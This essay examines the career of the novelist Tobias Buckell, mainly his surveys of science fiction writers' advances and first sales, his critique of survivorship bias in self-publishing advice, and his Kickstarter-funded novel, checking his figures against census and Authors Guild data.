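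Buckell's new story, "Category Six", comes closest to a policy proposal. Lord calls it a blueprint for restarting Caribbean cooperation, with transport links between the islands, mutual aid, and a place for both emigrants and people who have lost their homes. The transport links matter because agreements between island governments achieve little if people and goods can't move between islands.

All seven pieces in the anthology are fiction or poetry, so it covers only the literary third of the idea, with the scientists and policymakers yet to come. The name has since become closer to a genre label, which Lord said it wasn't. Jarrel De Matas interviewed Buckell during the pandemic for what became *Caribbean Futurism and Beyond*, and Buckell announced the book on his blog in August 2025. According to its subtitle, the book contains conversations with writers of folklore, fantasy, science and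 speculative fiction. Grouping authors this way is useful, but an institute would ask much more of them.

### Teaching, SFWA and the count of Black writers

Buckell has taught since 2019 at Stonecoast, the University of Southern Maine's master's programme in creative writing. In 2021 he also began teaching at Bluffton University, where he could offer the practical guidance he had missed as a student. He had already published two books that could help. *It's All Just a Draft* (2019) collects his blog posts on writing, and *Nascence* prints seventeen of his failed stories and explains what went wrong. Established writers rarely show students their failures, which are probably more instructive than another account of a success.

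He was vice-president of SFWA from 2020 to 2022. The 2020 census allows a closer check on his figure of 200 Black members in 1,000:

| Census group, 2020 | Share of US population | Members per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black alone | 12.4% | 124 |
| Black, alone or with another race | 14.2% | 142 |
| Two or more races | 10.2% | 102 |
| Hispanic, of any race | 18.7% | 187 |

The second row is the fairest test of Buckell's estimate, because he would want biracial writers included. By that measure, 200 becomes the right number once SFWA has about 1,400 members. He told Locus in 2020 that the association had grown since he made the estimate and that he still didn't think the number was anywhere near 200. So he had the proportion wrong, but by then the target may have been about right or even low. SFWA also can't close the gap by recruiting alone, because it admits writers largely on what they have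 sold, and editors have to buy that work first.

For years Buckell could read every book by a writer of colour that the genre's publishers brought out. Around 2018 he fell behind and felt guilty, then realised that this was good news because he could finally choose which ones to read.

He explained what the shortage does to people by telling the story of a woman he met in Cleveland. She had been the only Black student at her school, and she broke down at college under the pressure of being a model for everyone else. Her parents sent her to relatives in the Virgin Islands for six months. The taxi driver at the airport, the police and the governor whose picture hung on the wall were all Black, and she no longer had to represent anybody. One story can't show how common this is, but it helps explain why Buckell cares about numbers and not only about a few famous names.

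### The record to late 2026

Buckell's story "In the Halls of the Makeshift King" appeared in the July/August 2025 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction* and was a 2026 Locus Award finalist. Buckell calls it one of his more philosophical pieces. His story "Off the Rock" is in the anthology *Virgin Islands Noir*, scheduled for August 2026. He also still writes stories for his Patreon subscribers.

His most recent novel came out in 2024, and he has two more under way. By summer 2026 he had begun revising the first draft of *The Maroon* and was 23 percent of the way through revising *In Empire's Shadow*. He moved from Ohio to Scotland that year. In an October blog post, he gave his reasons as the threat of harassment by US immigration agents, the landscape and a better life for his family.

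## What writers earn: his surveys, arguments and own income, 1998–2026

In its first years, Buckell's blog followed his own submissions and rejections. By 2005, with *Crystal Rain* about to come out, he was also asking other novelists what their publishers had paid them. Boing Boing's *How much do science fiction writers earn?* called the resulting survey "something of a landmark study", since some publishers ask writers to keep their advances secret.

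### What publishers paid 108 novelists

Buckell used a form on his website to survey science fiction and fantasy novelists about their advances. They could stay anonymous, but most gave their names. He first reported on 74 responses, then on 108 in October 2005. Their first novels dated back as far as 1970, and the advances for those novels ranged from nothing to $40,000. The median was $5,000, or about $6,000 after Buckell adjusted for inflation.

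Eighty-nine of the authors had sold more than one book. The median advance for their latest novel was $12,500, typically after five to seven years and five to seven books. At least one fantasy writer had received $600,000, while no science fiction writer reported more than $45,000. Buckell had guessed from the first 74 responses that fantasy also paid better for first novels. With 108 responses, the median first-novel advance was $5,000 in both genres, and he wrote that he had been wrong.

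A novelist who sold one book a year at $12,500 would keep $10,625 after an agent's 15 percent, slightly less than the $10,700 or so that a full-time job at the US federal minimum wage paid in 2005. Yet 47 percent of respondents said they were full-time writers. Some must have had good royalties, foreign sales or a spouse with a salary, but Buckell had kept the form short and left royalties out. One reader, John Brown, asked him to collect yearly income next time. Those figures would have been more useful to anyone thinking of quitting a job to write.

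Buckell moved from averages to medians because readers kept worrying about the half-million-dollar advances. The change was also good because the averages he left in are inconsistent. He gives $6,494 for fantasy first novels and $7,000 for science fiction, but only $6,424 overall. An overall average has to fall between the averages of its parts, so either some books belonged to neither group or he made an arithmetic error. The averages for first novelists with and without agents combine to about $6,050, which doesn't match the overall figure either.

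The survey's most practical finding was about agents:

| Median advance | Publisher pays | Author keeps after any 15% commission |
|---|---|---|
| First novel, with agent | $6,000 | $5,100 |
| First novel, no agent | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Latest novel, with agent | $12,500 | $10,625 |
| Latest novel, no agent | $7,250 | $7,250 |

An agent must raise an advance by about 18 percent for the writer to break even. In both comparisons here, the writer with an agent ends up about 46 percent ahead. Buckell concluded that having an agent at any point increases an author's advance.

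The science fiction writer Geoffrey Landis objected within the hour that agents may turn away writers whose books will sell for $3,000, because agents live on commission. Buckell added the point to his post but did not change his conclusion. In 2007 another novelist, Gregory Frost, noted that many first-time authors hire an agent after a publisher has made an offer. In those cases the agent may get credit for money the publisher had already offered.

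Buckell also seems to have compared agented and unagented advances without adjusting for inflation. Jim C. Hines surveyed 247 first novelists in 2010, and Writer Beware's *First Novel Sales* breaks down his data by decade. The share of sales made directly to a publisher, without an agent, fell from 55 percent in the 1980s to 27 percent in the 2000s. If Buckell's respondents were similar, the unagented advances in his survey are older on average, and $3,500 in 1980 bought more than twice what it did in 2005.

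The figures for latest novels should be less affected by this, but only 16 percent of the established authors had no agent, so the $7,250 figure comes from about fourteen people. Agents probably raised advances, since they can get publishers to bid against each other, but I doubt the increase was close to the 70 percent in the table.

Nobody knows how typical the 108 were. An anonymous commenter suggested that authors with larger advances would be more willing to report them, which would push all the medians up. Part of the rise from $5,000 to $12,500 also comes from authors dropping out, because someone who got $5,000 once and never sold another book appears only in the first figure. Buckell charted individual careers but kept the charts private to protect people's anonymity. He saw advances rise in many careers and fall in some, so part of the increase was real.

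### The novels before the first sale

Buckell's second survey began with a conversation he overheard. A new writer, discouraged by rejections of his first novel, said he was trying to write a better query letter. Another writer told him he probably wouldn't sell that novel and ought to be writing another. Buckell agreed, but when he said so himself, someone challenged him to prove it.

In December 2006 he published answers from 150 novelists, mostly in science fiction and fantasy, with a large group from romance. Sixty-five percent had not broken in with the first novel they wrote. Buckell asked how many novels each had written before selling one:

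| Written before the first sale | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| One novel | 32% |
| Two | 13% |
| Three | 11% |
| Four | 8% |
| Five | 9% |
| Six | 3% |
| Seven or more | 13% |
| Some short fiction first | 6% |
| A lot of short fiction first | 5% |

As many people needed seven or more novels to make a sale as needed two. Buckell admitted that the wording was slightly confusing, and it is hard to tell whether "one" includes the novel that sold. He assumed it does, which roughly fits the 35 percent who said they had sold their first novel.

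He also asked whether they would recommend starting a career by selling the first novel you write. Twenty percent said yes and 18 percent said no, including half who chose "hell no". Most of the rest had sold a later book and couldn't say.

The survey is a good answer to the man with the query letter. It shows that a rejected first novel is normal among people who later succeed, and that many of them eventually rewrote and sold their early books. But everyone in the sample had sold a novel, as Buckell pointed out, so the survey can't be used to estimate a writer's chances. About twenty of the 150 had written seven or more novels, and the percentages would be the same whether another twenty people or twenty thousand had written seven and given up.

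### Advice from the winners

By 2013 the missing failures had become Buckell's main subject. Self-publishing enthusiasts kept telling him to release his novels as ebooks, saying he would keep 70 percent of the price and obviously make more money. He had been selling ebooks since 2001 and disliked these lectures, which he called "booksplaining".

The enthusiasts were right about the money per copy. A writer who sells an ebook directly at $4.99 keeps 70 percent, or about $3.49, far more than a publisher would pay on the same sale. A $5,000 advance leaves $4,250 after the agent's commission, so about 1,200 direct sales would match it, before the cost of a cover and an editor. The 70 percent share does not determine whether the book will sell that many copies.

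Buckell's essay *Survivorship Bias* came out on 27 May 2013. In its full title he called 90 percent of writing advice "bullshit right now", a figure he doesn't support in the text. He does include sales data from Mark Coker, the founder of Smashwords, which distributes self-published ebooks. Coker had charted the sales of every book on the site. A few sold enormously and the others formed a long tail, so Coker made a second chart without the top 100 to show the rest more clearly.

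Buckell then pointed out that nearly all the famous advisers were at the top of the curve, because people ask successful writers for advice. He compared taking their advice to asking lottery winners how to get rich. If 1,000 writers price their first ebook at 99 cents and ten become bestsellers, all ten can truthfully say that they charged 99 cents. Readers will conclude that the price worked, because nobody interviews the other 990, who charged the same. Buckell thought that many who followed the formulas and failed went quiet, which made the formulas look even better.

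His remedy was to look for the median and the failures. He read message boards where new authors were struggling to sell more than a few copies, and he tried several ways of self-publishing. He still earned more from publishers than from direct sales, "by a large margin", though he called this anecdotal. He wasn't telling anyone to stop self-publishing, since he was doing it too.

The novelist Chuck Wendig, who had also published both ways, backed him the same day in *You Got Some Booksplainin to Do* (terribleminds, 2013). Someone had argued that a thousand self-publishers earning a dollar each are doing better than a thousand authors who submit to publishers and earn nothing. Wendig replied that self-publishers can lose money on covers and editing, and that authors who get a publisher usually receive more than $5,000.

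A commenter called tbrookside thought Wendig had missed the point. If Buckell was going to count every self-published book that sold four copies, he should also count everyone who ever sent a novel to an agent and got nowhere. This is correct, and it is the biggest gap in the essay. The Smashwords curve includes the failures, while "traditional publishing" usually means only writers whom publishers accepted, as they had Buckell and his 108 novelists. But tbrookside also thought the charts were meant to prove self-publishing a bad idea, which Buckell had expressly denied. The curve is good evidence against copying bestsellers, but it does little to show that writers should choose a publisher over self-publishing.

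Skye Warren, a self-published author, objected on the same page that she made far more money on her own. She earned more per book and also sold more copies, though she hadn't worked out why. She wanted people to compare total earnings over about five years, as a fair comparison would. Her results are one more case of a writer who did well, but Buckell's margin in favour of publishers also reflects only one writer's experience.

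On the Writers of the Future forum, in a thread that Carpenter started as *Tobias Buckell* (2013), a member called ggeezz pointed out that the chart counted books rather than authors. Successful authors write more books, so the odds for authors were probably worse than Buckell had made them look. ggeezz also argued that average odds don't apply to every individual. Very few children who want to play professional basketball ever do, but nobody would have given the teenage LeBron James the average chance. To judge a particular book's chances, ggeezz suggested showing it to ten objective readers from its intended audience, but conceded that no data existed to turn their verdict into a probability. Connolly, in *Tobias Buckell on Suvivorship Bias*, recommended the essay to other self-publishers but rejected the lottery comparison, because a bestseller, unlike a winning ticket, has to appeal to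 a lot of people.

Buckell made the mistake of survivorship bias himself a little later, in an interview with TeleRead, a website about ebooks. He had heard that an Amazon representative said hybrid authors, who use publishers and also publish themselves, earned more on average than authors who did only one. Buckell thought this showed "where the smart money lies". A reader answered that hybrid authors tended to have older books to reissue, an existing audience and years of experience, and would probably have done well anyway.

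### *The Apocalypse Ocean*

The fourth Xenowealth novel had prompted the lectures. Chain bookshops had ordered fewer copies with each of the first three. Online orders made up for some of this, and *Sly Mongoose* sold slightly better in hardcover, but by late 2008 hardly any bookshops carried it. Tor had agreed to buy two more. Buckell raised the problem with his editor over lunch, and they decided he should write *Arctic Rising* instead.

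Soon afterwards a genetic heart defect put him in hospital, and a complication of the surgery left him able to work only a few hours a day. His savings ran out. For a year he didn't work on novels because he didn't expect to live long enough to finish one, which explains much of the gap between his 2008 and 2012 books.

Readers kept asking for more Xenowealth novels. In *How I Used Kickstarter to Reboot a Book Series*, Buckell explains that writing the next one and selling it online would have risked a year's work, and he knew from Kindle forums that some people sold fewer than ten copies. He used Kickstarter instead, where backers pay only if the pledges reach a target, so he could find out whether enough readers wanted the novel before he wrote it.

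Buckell wanted a profit at least equal to his first advance, the usual $5,000, which he had received for *Crystal Rain*. Printing would cost $2,000 or more, and he also had to cover design, copy-editing, postage and fees of 10 percent, so he set the target at $10,000. Backers could pay $25 for an ebook, $50 for a limited hardcover or $250 to read the novel as he wrote it.

Boing Boing's *Kickstarter project to fund another volume in Tobias Buckell's Xenowealth series* (2011) publicised the campaign on 12 October, when it was more than three weeks in and still short of its target. A rush of pledges on 15 October pushed it past the target, and it raised $11,652 in total, or about $10,490 after fees.

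Buckell estimated his profit on *The Apocalypse Ocean*, his sixth novel, at about $7,000, including extra sales and a bookshop's order. This was more than a typical first novel paid in his 2005 survey but less than a typical later one. The book earned less than *Arctic Rising*, but he owned it outright and hoped it would keep selling for years. He also received the pledges before he wrote the book. With his savings, they let him cut back to one freelance job, and over the next eleven months he wrote the novel, another called *The Trove* and a good part of *Hurricane Fever*.

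He was frank about his mistakes. He had launched at noon and lost the best hours of the first day, and he thought $25 was too much for an ebook. He paid about $800 extra to have 200 hardcovers properly printed, and they reached readers months late, in December 2012. For *Mitigated Futures*, a story collection he crowdfunded in 2012, he approved a proof with an error and had to reorder the hardcovers.

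He concluded that crowdfunding suited story collections, because most of the stories already existed and backers could get their ebooks almost immediately. His next campaign, for *Xenowealth: A Collection*, fits this conclusion. In *FAQ*, Buckell (2014) introduced the collection's stories to people who hadn't read the novels. In 2012 he had no doubt that he would write a fifth and last Xenowealth novel, *Desolation's Gap*, but in 2026 his website still listed four novels in the series.

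### A living from several sources

Buckell had freelanced full time since 2006, and fiction paid most of the bills in only some of those years. In 2013 it brought in more than half of his income, and he thought he could have lived on it if not for his medical debts.

He has since added smaller sources of income that don't depend on a publisher. He sells *It's All Just a Draft*, which reprints the results of both surveys, directly from his site. It began as a bundle of posts to send to people who wrote to him for advice, and he turned it into a book when others suggested it. By 2026 his Patreon page offered almost 50 stories and a novel, and that July he added "The Elephant's Song" for members paying $1 or more. At $1 a month each, about 350 members would bring in as much in a year as a $5,000 advance after commission.

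Living on a mixture like this is common. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, surveyed 5,699 published authors about their 2022 incomes. According to Publishers Weekly, 56 percent said that work such as teaching, editing and journalism more than doubled what they earned. Buckell's teaching has included public lectures. Bluffton University's *AI and Creative Writing* (2024) lists one called "Can Artificial Intelligence Write Decent Creative Fiction?"

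Prices rose by about half between 2005 and 2022, so Buckell's figures need adjusting before anyone sets them beside the Guild's:

| Median | In 2022 dollars |
|---|---|
| First-novel advance, Buckell's survey | $9,000 |
| Latest advance, authors with several books | $18,700 |
| The same after 15% commission | $15,900 |
| 2022 book income, all authors | $2,000 |
| 2022 book income, full-time, with trade publishers | $15,000 |
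| 2022 book income, full-time, self-published | $10,200 |

(The first row starts from his inflation-adjusted $6,000, because the first novels went back to 1970.) The $2,000 isn't a collapse, because the Guild asked about a year's income rather than the advance for a book, and it included part-time authors, who may have published nothing new that year. A novelist selling a book a year at Buckell's median would have kept about as much as the Guild's full-time authors with publishers earned. Finding out whether advances have kept up with prices would take another survey like his.

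The Guild's figures do bear on his argument with the self-publishers. Full-time authors who had been self-publishing for at least five years earned a median of $19,000 from books in 2022, more than double the 2018 figure. Their counterparts with trade publishers earned $15,000, up 11 percent. Among full-time authors who had lasted five years, Skye Warren's experience had become more typical than Buckell's. But that group excludes people who tried self-publishing and gave up, and among all full-time authors, those with trade publishers still earned more.
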